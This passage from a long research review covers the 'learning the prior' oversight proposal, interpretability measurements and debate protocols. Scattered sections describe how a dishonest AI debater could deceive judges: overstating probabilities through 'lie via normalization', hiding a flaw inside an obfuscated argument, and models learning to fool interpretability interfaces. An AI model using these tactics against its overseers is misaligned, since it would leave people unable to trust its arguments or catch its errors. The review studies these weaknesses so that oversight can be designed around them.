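The hope is that learning to imitate people's proposals will be easy compared with the rest of the training, and that searching the codes will be easier than searching the weights of a network. Christiano found both quite plausible in 2020, though he regarded training M_z in this way as an open problem. By construction, the codes also cover only world-models that amplified humans might propose. If an ordinary network does well because of a pattern that none of them would think of, no code will represent it.

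One reader worried that a large z might fill up with patterns that influence the models reading it but mean nothing to people. The reader thought that requiring z to resemble human writing would reduce this problem, but that a test strict enough to exclude every such pattern would also exclude anything beyond human ability. Christiano replied that z's only purpose is to help a person make predictions, so it should stay readable. This argument is convincing if a person does most of the predicting. If the "person" is mostly a large number of model calls, the argument depends on those models reading z as a person would.

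### Whether the helpers must generalise too

Every form of z so far relies on trained helpers, and another reader objected that this could bring back the original problem. The scheme is meant to avoid relying on any network's inductive bias to generalise from D to D*. But if a helper is trained to assist people with questions from D and then assists them with questions from D*, the labels on D* depend on how that helper generalises.

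As with M_L and M_test, Christiano proposed training the question-answering helpers, separately or jointly, on questions from both sets.

M_z needs a different argument, because a question about dam releases in a dry year may lead people to a passage of z that no question in D led them to. If training never involved that passage, its content would depend on M_z's own bias. Christiano's reply relies on the model that evaluates the prior. If z contains a passage that is of no use on D, training rewards that model for finding it and showing that z is more complicated than it needs to be. The model should therefore visit every position in z during training. He thinks these visits don't have to be explicit, as long as each position comes up somewhere in the exponentially large tree of arguments that amplification or debate represents.

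This protection is no more reliable than the amplification or debate that provides it. An actual debate follows one branch of the tree, so most passages go unread, and a bad one goes unnoticed unless a debater can tell that it is worth attacking. There is also some tension with the scheme's aim, because a passage that helps only with D* does not improve the fit to D, so it stays in z only if people find z at least as plausible with it as without it.

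### From a written world-model to the network's weights

About a year after proposing the scheme, Christiano told the same reader that he had originally imagined z* as a text much bigger than a neural network, with a network somehow distilling it. By then he had largely given up on this idea, partly because of problems with debates over very long arguments.

He now started from the idea that the weights of a network trained on D already summarise D, and that the scheme only has to compete with that summary. He therefore expected z* to be about the same size as the weights, and it would have to resemble them to compete. He thought z* should reflect the structure of the *unaligned network*, the one that ordinary training on D would produce, instead of coming from a second model that outputs everything the first one has learned.

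Christiano found this really hard and wondered whether it was in some sense just a restatement of the original problem. People would need what the network had learned in a form they could use to reason about D*, and he did not know what that would look like. He set aside limited reading time and assumed that people could study z in detail even if it were as large as the network. If that worked, he expected it to be straightforward to extend the approach to people with less time.

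Irving reached a similar view in *learning the smooth prior* (January 2021). He writes that nobody believes a wall of text is the right form for z. He would prefer a generative network that produces statements on request, so that none has to be stored beforehand. Each statement would probably come with a probability, and people could ask the network what it means by "husky" or "fluffy". The final system may then have no separate object called the prior, and Irving thinks z will likely end up being the network's weights.

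According to Irving, Christiano hopes that amplification and debate can contain an essentially exact representation of the structure the network uses, so that each step in its computation has a counterpart in an argument people can follow. Irving suspects that this is impractical. He would want a way to stop pursuing questions the process cannot resolve and admit uncertainty about them, hoping that it can still settle a vast number of others.

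If z consists of weights from ordinary training, it also inherits the prior that the scheme was supposed to replace. It would differ from the unaligned network in that people would understand it well enough to reject the parts they find implausible.

### A network with written labels

Barnes describes a form of z that might make this possible, a neural network with notes on what its parts do. For example, neuron 327 might be labelled as indicating dog ears, and the final neuron as indicating a husky. To label a new photograph, a person runs the network and checks which annotated parts are active. In a picture of a husky on grass, they might see that the circuits for a fluffy coat, pointed ears and a tail are active, and conclude from those that the dog is a husky.

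The blind labeller could now do the job, because the low-level vision can remain a black box. The notes can also be much shorter than a text containing everything in the weights. The search adjusts weights and notes together, looking for a combination that people find plausible and that helps them predict D. It can start from a network already trained on D, which will have useful features of dogs.

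Barnes doesn't know what kind of notes would let a person understand a computation well enough to use all its knowledge or judge how plausible it is. In the case of dogs, the parts have familiar names, but a network that forecasts floods or predicts how proteins fold may work with quantities that have no name.

### Microscope AI

Chris Olah, who then led a team at OpenAI that studied the insides of neural networks, had already suggested that people could use networks by learning from what is inside them. Evan Hubinger described this idea, called *Microscope AI*, in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (2019). Researchers train a model to predict some data, study its insides to find out what it has learned, and use that knowledge to decide what to do. The model never acts in the world. Olah contrasts Google Translate, which outputs translations, with an interface that would give people access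 to all the linguistic knowledge Google Translate contains.

Olah thinks of this as reversing the work of a compiler, turning a network back into code that people can understand. The code might be as long as the Linux kernel, but it would be faithful to the network. He bases this view on observing that networks seem to learn meaningful features, and he believes people could understand them all if they were willing to inspect every neuron.

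Barnes sees Microscope AI and learning the prior as converging. Microscope AI trains a network and then extracts something people can understand, while learning the prior searches directly among things people can understand. Both fail if no such object exists for the network in question. *Notes on learning the prior* suggests that if z has to be the weights, learning the prior may reduce to a version of Microscope AI, and researchers might do better to work on interpretability directly.

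Microscope AI would still differ in that the network's own bias determines what it learns, and people read the result afterwards. In learning the prior, their judgement of plausibility affects the search itself. This could steer training away from the snow rule. But Olah and his co-authors warn, in a passage Hubinger quotes, that training a model to look right in an interpretability interface may teach it to fool the people who use the interface.

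Olah generally agrees that microscopes are unlikely to be competitive with agents. He has found that more capable models tend to have clearer concepts than weaker ones, and he expects interpretability to keep getting easier until models reach about human level. After that, he thinks the concepts will stay crisp but become alien. Hubinger suggests that interpretability may decline at that point because the reader is an unaided human, and that an amplified human might still understand the concepts. The proposal would then depend on amplification, which it was meant to improve.

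### How much of a network current methods explain

Since then, researchers have built something fairly close to Barnes's annotated network. A language model alternates between attention layers, which move information from one word to another, and blocks of neurons called MLPs. A *transcoder* is a trained substitute for an MLP. It contains a great many features, but only a few are active at any time, which gives people some chance of saying what each one stands for. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature can contribute to the output of its own layer's MLP and every later MLP. Replacing all the MLPs gives a "replacement model", whose features people can label.

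*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that a substitute model whose activations come entirely from cross-layer transcoders predicts the same most likely next token (a word or part of a word) as the original on only about half of prompts from the Pile, a large collection of text.

Researchers can match the original model exactly on a single prompt by keeping its attention patterns and adding a correction at each layer. But according to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), these corrections contain whatever the transcoders failed to capture. The survey also describes circuits built from sparse autoencoder features, which are a related kind. The circuits that researchers interpreted had a faithfulness score of 0.21, where 1 would mean that the circuit alone did as well as the full model. Removing the error terms severely disrupted the model.

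Other measurements look much better. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), the replacement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters chose the same token as the original 98.7 per cent of the time. The test used only 50 prompts for each stage of the process under study, so it covers far less text than the Pile. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaced all 32 MLPs in the image generator FLUX.1 [schnell], without correction terms, and compared the resulting images with the originals on 512 prompts. The images were qualitatively the same, though not identical.

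High agreement can also mean less than it seems to, because many tokens are easy to predict. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) tried to explain what further training had changed in a reasoning model. The base model already agreed with the reasoning model on 60.8 per cent of tokens. Adding adapters with an average of ten active features raised agreement to 90.8 per cent, close to the 91.5 per cent from retraining the MLPs directly. This is impressive for so few features, but they account only for the difference between the two models and leave the base model as opaque as before.

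The adapters also show that a good fit doesn't mean each part does the same job as its counterpart. One version was trained without a loss term that ties the adapter layers to the layers they imitate. Its internal states still had a low error, but when the researchers combined some of its layers with layers of the finished model, the outputs diverged much more. A label that was correct for one version might therefore have been wrong for the other.

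It is also unclear how much transcoders add to the neurons they replace. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examined six transcoders for Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion parameters and found that many of their features are effectively individual neurons. It scored each substitute for a layer on how closely it matched the way the layer's output responds to small changes in its input, with 1 as a perfect match. Features that were not neurons added only about 0.1 to the score in all but the last few layers, and in late layers the transcoders scored 0.1 to 0.2 lower than a selection of the layer's neurons. Barnes's example of a note on neuron 327 may therefore be less naive than it looks, though this doesn't make the neurons any easier to name.

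Given these results, the designers of an annotated z could keep only the explained part of the network and lose accuracy, or they could include the corrections and keep a part that nobody has annotated. Including the corrections would also make people depend again on how the unaligned network generalises to questions from D*, because the corrections for each prompt come from running the original network on that prompt.

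Including them would raise the score, just as putting instructions to copy a large network in z does. Over a billion examples, even a small gain in accuracy on each one outweighs any ordinary judgement of implausibility.

### Labels that fit the data and misname the circuit

A complete set of labels might still be wrong. In the husky data, a circuit that detects snow is active in exactly the same pictures as one that detects huskies. If the search attaches the note "husky" to the snow circuit, people who trust the note will classify every husky in D correctly, and the likelihood will be as high as with an accurate note. On D*, however, the circuit will not respond to a husky on grass.

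Barnes relies on the prior to prevent this. People judge whether the network's structure makes sense given its notes, as well as whether each note sounds reasonable. If they saw that a high value in the "snow detector" was enough to set off the "husky detector", with no contribution from ears, tail or coat, they could reject the combination as implausible.

That works if the notes on the earlier parts are accurate. But the search also chooses those notes, and it could mislabel the whole chain consistently. If the circuit for snow carried the note "thick white fur", a husky detector that depended on it would look sensible. People could expose this mistake by running the network on photographs of snow without any dogs, but only if they suspected snow and knew what it looks like. In a network that forecasts floods, the equivalent of snow might be a combination of a thousand measurements that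 nobody has thought of separating from what the note describes.

The search also favours such chains, because a note scores higher when people find it plausible, whether or not it is true. Checking notes one at a time would miss errors in how they fit together, and a competitive network could have millions of notes. People would need a way to judge the probability that all the notes are true at once.

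## Estimating the prior probability of a large world-model by debate

The search for z* needs a value of log P(z) for every candidate. *Notes on learning the prior* takes P(z) to be the probability that every statement in z is true. A person can weigh a few statements at once, but z may contain millions, and its probability depends on how they are related.

Suppose z has 1,000 statements and people give each a probability of 0.99. If the statements are independent, the probability that all of them are true is 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004. If they are 1,000 rewordings of a single statement, they are true or false together, and the probability is about 0.99. The log prior is about −10.05 nats in the first case and −0.01 in the second. In the husky example, the snow rule gained 0.05 nats per photograph, so confusing the two cases would affect the search as much as about 200 photographs.

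If a world-model z contains even one impossible statement, such as a logical contradiction, then P(z) is zero, so P(z) can depend entirely on a statement nobody has looked at.

Barnes's suggestion that people compare texts instead of rating them doesn't avoid the difficulty, because a person comparing two candidates that differ in one statement still has to take the rest of z into account. The ratio of the candidates' priors is the ratio of the probabilities of the two versions of that statement *given everything else in z*.

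### From huskies to tomatoes

Irving illustrates the problem with a chain of statements. The first is that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf. The second changes the ending to "very similar to a wolf", and the third changes "large" to "big". After many more small changes, the chain reaches "Tomatoes are usually red". Irving supposes that each statement has a probability of about 0.9. Any group of statements from the husky end also has a joint probability of about 0.9, because they are nearly equivalent. Adding the tomato statement lowers this to about 0.81, because it is almost independent of the husky statements.

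Such chains are likely if a neural network generates the statements in z. These networks often represent a sentence as a point in a continuous space, and points between two sentences produce intermediate ones. *Notes on learning the prior* cites an experiment by Bowman and colleagues in which the intermediate sentences were almost always grammatical and often shared a topic and vocabulary with their neighbours. The chains in this experiment were messier than Irving's. One went straight from "i can't do it" to "i can do it", and a z that asserted both would have a probability of zero.

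The chain rules out two shortcuts. We can't assume that each statement depends on only a few others, say ten, because a network can easily produce more than ten close rewordings of any statement. We also can't sort the statements into clusters and treat the clusters as independent, because a statement halfway between two clusters is related to both, so the clusters have no natural boundary.

As an invented example, consider a chain of 1,001 statements, each with a probability of 0.9. Suppose that when one is true, the next is true with a probability of 0.999, and that each statement depends on the earlier ones only through the one just before it. If the first statement is true, the tenth after it has a probability of 0.99, the hundredth has 0.94, and the last has 0.90, the same as if it were unrelated to the first. The dependence fades gradually, with no point at which it stops. The probability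 that the whole chain is true is 0.9 × 0.999^1000, or about 0.33. Treating the statements as independent would give about 10^−46, and treating them as one statement would give 0.9.

Irving observes that people deal with smaller versions of this problem all the time, mostly by framing an argument around a few statements whose connections they can think through. This works less well when an opponent chooses the statements. A debater who wanted to discredit a good z could present a hundred rewordings of the same claim as if they were independent. If each had a probability of 0.99, their joint probability would seem to be only 0.37.

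### A debate that splits the world-model in half

In a discussion with Irving, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah suggested that ordinary debate could estimate P(z). In his example, one debater, Alice, claims that P(z) is 10^−30. She splits z into halves and gives the first a probability of 10^−13 and the second a probability of 10^−17 if the first is true. Bob agrees about the first half but gives the second 10^−11, so he claims that P(z) is 10^−24. They keep splitting the part they disagree about until it is a single sentence, such as "a husky is a type of dog". Alice says that its probability given the rest of z is 0.99, because it has a probability of 0.99 on its own and nothing else in z changes that. Shah expected a fairly standard debate from there.

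With 1,000 sentences, this takes only about ten splits. But the debaters' figures for the second half differ by a factor of a million, and the difference may be spread evenly over its 500 sentences. Alice would then give about 0.963 to a sentence that Bob gives 0.99. When Alice miscounted the primes, her error had to lead to a false claim about one number, which the judge could check. Here the judge would have to decide between 0.963 and 0.99, and Irving thinks it is hard to get well-calibrated probabilities from people even for single statements.

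Irving himself objected that people judge only one or two statements at the end of the debate, and the debaters do almost everything else. If those judgements are enough to reconstruct P(z), then P(z) must be computable from the probabilities of pairs of statements. The general version, which Irving calls the *n-way assumption*, is that P(z) can be computed from the joint probabilities of all groups of n statements. He says he does not know how to do the computation.

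Shah replied that the debaters would keep arguing about how probable one sentence is given all the others, since people cannot judge this immediately. They would quote from the rest of z as they would from any large reference work, so the last step need not be a direct judgement about a pair. He asked whether debates about ordinary questions wouldn't also be impossible if this were impossible.

Irving answered that a debate method can work for some questions and fail for others. Neither of them knew what the transcript of such a debate would look like. Irving, who had thought about it for longer, took his failure to find a protocol as evidence that one may not exist, or at least that finding one will take work.

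Quotation works well when one passage is decisive, as when z says elsewhere that huskies are a breed of cat. But suppose 500 other statements each independently lower the odds that a husky is a dog by 1 per cent. Together they reduce the probability that it is a dog from 0.99 to about 0.39. Bob can quote any one of them, and Alice can truthfully reply that it makes almost no difference. To win, Bob has to establish their combined effect, which is again a question about a large set of statements.

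In Filan's interview *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving*, recorded in 2022, Irving says that protocols like debate aim to find the part of an enormous explanation that most affects whether a person will agree. The prior probability P(z) of a world-model z may have no such part, because every statement in z contributes to it.

In a later comment, Irving describes amplification and debate as faster ways to evaluate a large computation. In principle, one could instead follow every branch, which would take an exponential amount of work. For the prime-counting question, this means checking every number in the range. For P(z), someone must first define a computation whose steps people can judge correctly, even if nobody could carry it out in full. Irving warns that if people are systematically biased, the full computation may already be unsafe. For example, if people always treated rewordings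 as independent, a perfect debate would reproduce their mistake.

### Why small groups of statements are not enough

A four-sided die refutes the n-way assumption for n = 2, if the assumption is taken literally. *Notes on learning the prior* compares two sets of three events. In the first set, the events are that the die lands on 1 or 2, on 1 or 3, and on 1 or 4. The second set replaces the last event with the die landing on 2 or 3.

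| Events | Each event | Each pair together | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1,2}, {1,3}, {1,4} | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| {1,2}, {1,3}, {2,3} | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |

All three events in the first set happen if the die lands on 1, but no roll makes all three events in the second set happen. Since the single and pairwise probabilities are the same in both sets, no formula that uses only these can give the right joint probability for both. Assuming independence gives 1/8, which is wrong in both cases. A dishonest debater could cite the correct pairwise probabilities as evidence for a false joint probability.

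Larger groups have the same problem. Suppose we toss 20 fair coins and make 21 statements about the result. For each coin, one statement says that it landed heads, and the last statement says that the number of heads is even. Any 20 of these statements have a joint probability of 2^−20, and so do all 21, since 20 is even. If the last statement instead says that the number of heads is odd, any 20 statements still have a joint probability of 2^−20, but the 21 can't all be true.

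A debate might still handle this case, because an honest debater can point out that 20 heads is an even number. The die and coin examples show that the formula can fail, but a debater may have a short counterargument even when it does. *Notes on learning the prior* therefore proposes studying which kinds of dependence make the n-way assumption fail. Designers could then try to exclude arguments that exploit those kinds of dependence, or show that such arguments always have much simpler rebuttals. Nobody has yet classified these kinds of dependence.

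Pairs are enough in some cases. Irving mentions the Wiener process, a mathematical model of a randomly drifting particle, in which knowing the particle's position at one moment makes its earlier and later movements independent. Pairs were also enough to compute the 0.33 for the invented chain of 1,001 statements, but only because, by assumption, each statement depends on the earlier ones solely through its immediate predecessor. Irving hopes that people could choose groups of statements that isolate the dependence in a similar way, though he calls this a vague intuition.

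### Room for error

Shah doubted that an approximately true assumption would be safe. As debaters become more capable, they can search more arguments and may eventually find one that exploits the gap between the assumption and the truth. He suggested increasing n along with the debaters' ability, or showing that a slightly wrong prior does no harm in practice.

Irving replied that even a very intelligent opponent may not be able to exploit a small inaccuracy without limit. Computer arithmetic is slightly wrong because computers round numbers, but some calculations are *backward stable*, meaning the result is always the exact answer to a problem very close to the original. This guarantee holds even if an opponent chooses the inputs, however intelligent the opponent is. If designers understood how the n-way assumption fails, they could likewise add a safety margin that covers the failures and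 does not have to grow with the debaters' intelligence.

The margin needed depends on how much the probabilities of small groups leave undetermined. For the die, the pairwise probabilities allow the probability of all three events happening together to be anywhere from 0 to 1/4. The search uses logarithms, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so no finite margin covers the difference between an improbable world-model and one that contradicts itself. Designers would need another way to exclude hidden contradictions before a margin could help.

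Irving was unsure that learning the prior would work. Commenting later on *Notes on learning the prior*, he agreed that the problem is hard to get around. He did not see how a model could convey statistical knowledge to people without a simplifying assumption. He thought this left two ways to achieve safety. The assumption could be accurate enough that the remaining gap is smaller than the available safety margins, or a solution to eliciting latent knowledge could make it possible to restrict the model to acting on knowledge that people can interpret.

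### Probabilities around a loop

The probabilities of mutually exclusive alternatives that cover every possibility must add up to 1. Adjusting them so that they do is called *normalisation*, and Irving thinks a debater could cheat by getting it wrong, a strategy he calls "lie via normalization". He imagines a very long chain of statements that eventually returns to its starting point, and a debate that can cover only a small part of the loop. The debater claims a high probability for whichever part is under discussion. Each claim fits with its neighbours, but the claims for the whole loop add up to far more than 1.

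Suppose people ask a debater which week of the year a river will peak, and the debater gives a probability of 10 per cent to whichever week they ask about. Neighbouring weeks should have similar probabilities, and these do, so a debate about early March would not reveal a problem. But the probabilities for all 52 weeks add up to 520 per cent. Comparing neighbouring weeks can show that they are about equally likely, but that would also be true if each had a probability of 2 per cent.

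This strategy is harmful because it overstates the prior of whatever is under discussion, which can change the answer to a particular question. If it overstated the prior of every candidate z by the same factor, the search would still pick the same winner.

Irving thinks a working version of learning the prior would need a way to estimate the total, which ordinary debate lacks. Such a method could sample statements from around the loop and penalise the network if their probabilities were consistently too high. In the river example, the probabilities for ten randomly chosen weeks would average 10 per cent, and multiplying by 52 would reveal the problem by giving a total of 520 per cent. The network would not have to store the statements in advance, so this could work even if z consisted of the network's weights.

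Sampling is less reliable if the probability is concentrated in a few alternatives. If nearly all of it belongs to ten alternatives out of a billion, a random sample of a thousand will almost certainly miss them and give an estimated total close to zero. The sampler would then need some idea of where to look. Irving leaves the details of the protocol open.

### Comparing answers across debates

Cross-examination is a debate rule that lets one debater question separate copies of the other. The copies can't coordinate their answers, so a debater who makes things up is likely to contradict itself. But the rule exposes contradictions only within a single debate.

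Irving illustrates this limit with an argument from the economist Tyler Cowen, without vouching for the economics. The argument is that economic stimulus makes sense only if supply is elastic, meaning that the quantity producers supply responds strongly to price, and that a higher minimum wage makes sense only if supply is inelastic. Suppose one person asks a model about stimulus, another asks about the minimum wage, and the model recommends both. If the two questions came up in the same debate, an opponent could go back to the point where they diverged and ask whether supply is elastic, and either answer would contradict one of the recommendations. In separate debates, the model can give a different answer about elasticity in each.

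Hubinger proposes a rule, "cross-examination of the zeroth debater", that lets a debater question the opposing model as it was before it saw the current question. In the debate about stimulus, the opponent could report what the model would have said about the minimum wage and point out the conflict. This rewards consistency across all the debates the model might take part in.

The opponent still has to find the right questions and fit the answers into the debate. Two answers are enough for the elasticities. For the river, the answers for any ten weeks add up to no more than 100 per cent, so the opponent has to cite at least eleven. On a loop of a billion equally likely alternatives, a debater could claim that each has a probability of one in a hundred million, which is ten times too high. The opponent would then have to cite more than a hundred million answers to prove that they can't all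 be right, or persuade the judge to trust a sample.

Hubinger connects this rule with his proposal *AI safety via market making*. One model, the market, predicts what a person will conclude about a question after hearing the arguments. A second model, the trader, tries to change that prediction by showing the person relevant information, including the market's probabilities on other questions. Hubinger suggests that the market is in effect a z, and that the trader's incentive to expose conflicts makes the market globally consistent.

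Hubinger acknowledges that market making has the same weakness. If an inconsistency is spread over so many answers that the trader cannot show it to a person, nothing corrects it. The method assumes that every tree of arguments has a summary short enough for a person to read, which he considers very similar to the n-way assumption.

Hubinger also suggests letting transcripts contain pointers, like links on a web page, to text that the person doesn't read directly. The person could pass a pointer back to the market and ask for help with the text it points to. In theory, this extends both imitative amplification and market making from problems a computer can solve in exponential time to every problem a computer can decide at all. He says the practical implications are very unclear. Pointers let a person refer to a billion probabilities, but the person still has to trust the market's account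 of what they add up to.

### Scoring labels by how well they predict one another

In more recent work, a language model judges how well a set of statements fits together. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM). ICM labels a set of examples without outside supervision, for instance by marking solutions to maths problems as correct or incorrect. Such a set of labels is like a small z made up of statements that particular solutions are right or wrong.

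ICM scores a set of labels by hiding each label in turn, using a pretrained model to compute that label's probability given all the others, and adding up the logarithms. This sum, the set's *mutual predictability*, is high when the labels seem to follow a single concept that the model has learned, such as mathematical correctness. A second term penalises contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same problem as correct. The search usually starts from eight random labels, then adds or revises one at a time. It keeps every change that improves the score and occasionally keeps one that doesn't, which helps it recover from a bad start.

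Wen and colleagues then trained Llama models on the resulting labels and compared them with models trained on the benchmark's correct labels or, for the Alpaca task, on ordinary human labels.

| Task | Accuracy with ICM's labels | Accuracy with comparison labels |
|---|---|---|
| Checking maths solutions (GSM8K) | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) |
| Recognising true answers (TruthfulQA) | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) |
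| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply (Alpaca) | 68.0% | 65.5% (human labels) |
| Guessing an author's gender | 79.7% | 80.5% (correct labels) |

People guessed the author's gender correctly only about 60 per cent of the time, so the method drew out an ability that human labels would not have drawn out. Wen and colleagues also used the method to train a reward model for an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. Another model scored this assistant about as high overall as one trained with high-quality human labels, but lower on maths and coding.

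Wen and colleagues designed a task to defeat ICM. They built a dataset in which the poem labelled better was always the one that mentioned the sun, and prompted the model only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing, because the model's concept of a good poem does not involve the sun.

This failure matters for learning the prior because all the probabilities in ICM's score come from the pretrained model. ICM finds labels that fit the model's own concepts, and people's judgement of what is plausible doesn't affect the score. In the husky photographs, labels based on snow would predict one another at least as well as labels based on the dogs. If the model's prior favoured the snow rule, ICM could confirm that preference. Wen and colleagues say that people would still need to check whether a model interprets its instructions as intended, possibly using scalable oversight.

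Mutual predictability also differs from the quantity that the search for z* needs. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, compare it with the logarithm of a true joint probability. If s₁, s₂ and so on are the statements in z, the two formulas are

log P(z) = Σ log P(sᵢ | s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁)

mutual predictability = Σ log P(sᵢ | all the other statements)

The first formula uses the chain rule of probability, which conditions each statement only on the ones before it. The second also conditions each statement on the ones after it, so it counts the same dependence more than once.

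If z labels 1,000 exact rewordings of a statement as true, and the statement has a probability of 0.99, the chain rule gives 0.99 for the first and 1 for each of the others, so P(z) is 0.99. If z instead labels all 1,000 false, P(z) is 0.01. In both cases, any one label is certain once the other 999 are known, so mutual predictability is zero, which would correspond to a probability of 1. Two incompatible possibilities can't both have a probability of 1, so the score isn't a normalised probability. It also no longer favours the all-true version over the all-false one.

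Something similar happened in practice when Wen and colleagues removed the penalty for contradictions on the Alpaca task. They almost always ended up with the same label on every example, which can make the labels highly predictable.

Qiu and colleagues use the chain-rule version, which they call *coherence*. For a language model, even this only approximates a joint probability, because the result can depend on the order of the statements. They say nobody has yet found a formal bound on the error. A model can at least compute the last term when z is very long, whereas a person would have to judge one statement in light of all the others.

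Qiu and colleagues gave a small model (0.6 billion parameters) groups of about five related maths problems, with solutions by the much stronger GPT-5. Some solutions were honest, and others were deliberately wrong but convincing. The small model assigned higher probabilities to the deceptive solutions when it scored them separately, but the honest ones scored higher when the researchers measured how much the solutions in a group helped to predict one another. This gives some support to the idea that a weak judge can learn something from how statements fit together. But GPT-5 produced the deceptive solutions on request, and Qiu and colleagues don't know whether the measure would detect deception that arises naturally or through training against the measure.

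Coherence can also increase without any gain in truth. In another experiment, Claude 3.5 Haiku repeatedly rewrote its answers to 12 scientific and 4 emotional questions, each time taking its other answers into account. The scientific answers gradually took on the style of the emotional ones, until the model described photosynthesis in terms of a "sacred invitation". Qiu and colleagues call this setup lightly cherry-picked. They also concede that if the prior does not favour the truth strongly enough, the search may settle on answers that are coherent but false. Learning the prior is meant for such cases, so it can't use the network's own sense of coherence in place of P(z).

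### Low-dimensional structure in language models

Irving called the n-way assumption in some sense an assumption about dimensions, meaning that a few quantities would determine a very large set of probabilities. Researchers have since found a related pattern in language models. A model gives each possible next token a score, called a *logit*, then converts the scores into probabilities. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025) arranges these scores in a large table, with a row for each text so far and a column for each pair of a possible continuation and a token that could follow it.

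A table has low rank if every row is a weighted sum of the same few rows. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) builds on the observation that this holds for modern language models when each row lists a model's scores for what follows a given text. The scores for a few texts then determine the scores for any other. This makes it more plausible that a simple structure could underlie a vast number of probabilities. But the table contains predictions of the next words, while P(z) is about whether people should believe a set of statements. Low rank also does not imply that groups of two or three statements are enough to estimate P(z), or that a person could judge the few rows that determine the rest.

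Irving returned to the idea of low-dimensional structure in 2026 in *Thousand-dimensional structure*, a post written with David Africa for Resolution, the research organisation Irving co-founded. The post is about the characters, or personas, that language models acquire in training. Models trained to write insecure code can start to behave badly in many unrelated ways, which suggests that a few underlying traits affect a wide range of behaviour. Africa and Irving hope that about a thousand dimensions might describe how such behaviours are linked, far fewer than the trillions of parameters in a modern model.

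The post says that research on personas could supply "a prior", by which it means the character a model has before scalable oversight shapes it further. It offers no way to estimate the joint probability of a large set of statements, so the problem Irving described in 2021 remains open. If the hope proved correct, the problem could become less urgent, because some oversight methods might be safe for models that are already roughly honest, even if those methods are not safe in general. Africa and Irving also worry that correcting a thousand known dimensions might push bad behaviour into a thousand others that nobody is measuring.

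## When debaters can hide a flaw in a large argument

Learning the prior relies on debate or amplification both to judge how plausible z is and to apply it to new questions. Because a debate follows only one branch of a large argument, it depends on the opposing debater to find any flaw. Barnes and Christiano (2020) found in *Debate update*, through experiments with human debaters and judges, that a dishonest debater can often construct an argument whose flaw neither side can locate.

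### A false claim that a number has no factors

Barnes and Christiano call this the *obfuscated arguments problem* and illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 2,048-bit number that is the product of two primes nobody knows. Fast tests can show that a number is not prime without finding its factors. The debaters are asked whether RSA-2048 has any factors. The honest debater says yes, reports the result of such a test, and proves that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater says no, picks a number X, and claims that there is no factor below X and none above it.

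At least one of these claims is false, and both debaters know it. But the honest debater has to guess which half to challenge, because a reliable way to tell could be repeated to factor RSA-2048, which no known method can do in a feasible time. The chance of guessing right ten times in a row is 1 in 1,024, and narrowing the range to a single number takes about a thousand guesses. After a wrong guess, the debate continues inside a range that contains no factor, so the dishonest debater's remaining claims are all true.

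The dishonest debater can make the same complaint about the honest proof, saying that some step must be wrong but that it is unclear which. The judge then sees two long arguments, each with one debater defending every step and the other saying that any given step is probably right but that there is a flaw somewhere. Checking a few steps rarely distinguishes the two, because all the steps of the honest proof are correct and so are almost all the steps of the dishonest one. If an argument has a thousand steps and one is false, checking a hundred at random misses the flaw nine times in ten. A judge who could check nearly all of them would not need a debate, because the debaters could write out their arguments in full and a model trained to imitate people could check every step.

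Barnes and Christiano don't think RSA-2048 itself would defeat a debate. The honest debater might persuade the judge that a mistake in the primality proof would be much easier to find than a factor, so failing to find a mistake is good evidence that the proof is correct. They had more trouble with ordinary physics problems, such as those about icebergs and a ball on a string. They thought debaters could construct obfuscated arguments for every physics question they were studying, and that a judge could not tell these arguments from honest ones.

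The recipe starts with an answer that may be false. The debater looks for a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The subclaim should sound like something an honest debater would say and support the answer if the judge accepts it. After repeating this many times, a debater with a wrong answer has many substantial claims, some of them false, but doesn't know which ones.

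Honest arguments about the same questions were also long and depended on many steps. Barnes and Christiano give two honest argument trees, each of which had about 30 nodes with less than half of it written out. The largest disagreement about any final claim was between roughly 100 per cent and 96 per cent. The judge would often have needed to be at least 99 per cent confident to side with the honest debater, and Barnes and Christiano thought this was probably unreasonable.

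The result that debate can settle any question in PSPACE assumes perfect debaters, so it is weaker if debaters can hide a flaw in a large argument. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the honest debater has limited computing power, people can trust essentially only the conclusions it has enough power to verify. Arguments may then have to be small compared with the computation used in training. Barnes and Christiano expect the same limit to apply to amplification.

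They also mentioned learning the prior as a possible way forward, since a debater could cite a trusted z for lessons learned from data. But when z is very large, people need debates about long arguments to decide whether to trust it.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoided obfuscation in doubly-efficient debate by making the debaters write out the full argument in steps a person could judge. This is often impractical because, as *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains, the full argument may be far too long for an AI to write out, even when the AI's own computation is short.

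In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a protocol that again follows a single branch but no longer requires the honest side to find the flaw. The description here follows the July 2026 revision, which corrects an error in the main theorem. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error and joined as co-authors.

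Alice, the *prover*, and Bob, the *estimator*, play a zero-sum game. Alice answers a yes-or-no question and breaks her answer down into subclaims. Bob only estimates how probable each subclaim is.

1. Alice gives her answer, and Bob gives a probability that the correct answer is yes. Alice receives a small stake multiplied by the probability Bob gave to her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into a fixed number of subclaims that together determine whether it is true.
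3. Bob assigns a probability to each combination of true and false subclaims. These imply a new probability for the current claim.
4. If Alice said "too low", she receives the new probability minus the old one, multiplied by the stake for that round. If she said "too high", the sign is reversed, and if she said "about right", she receives nothing.
5. Alice picks one subclaim to continue with, and Bob's probability for it carries over. The stake goes up, and the debate returns to step 2.
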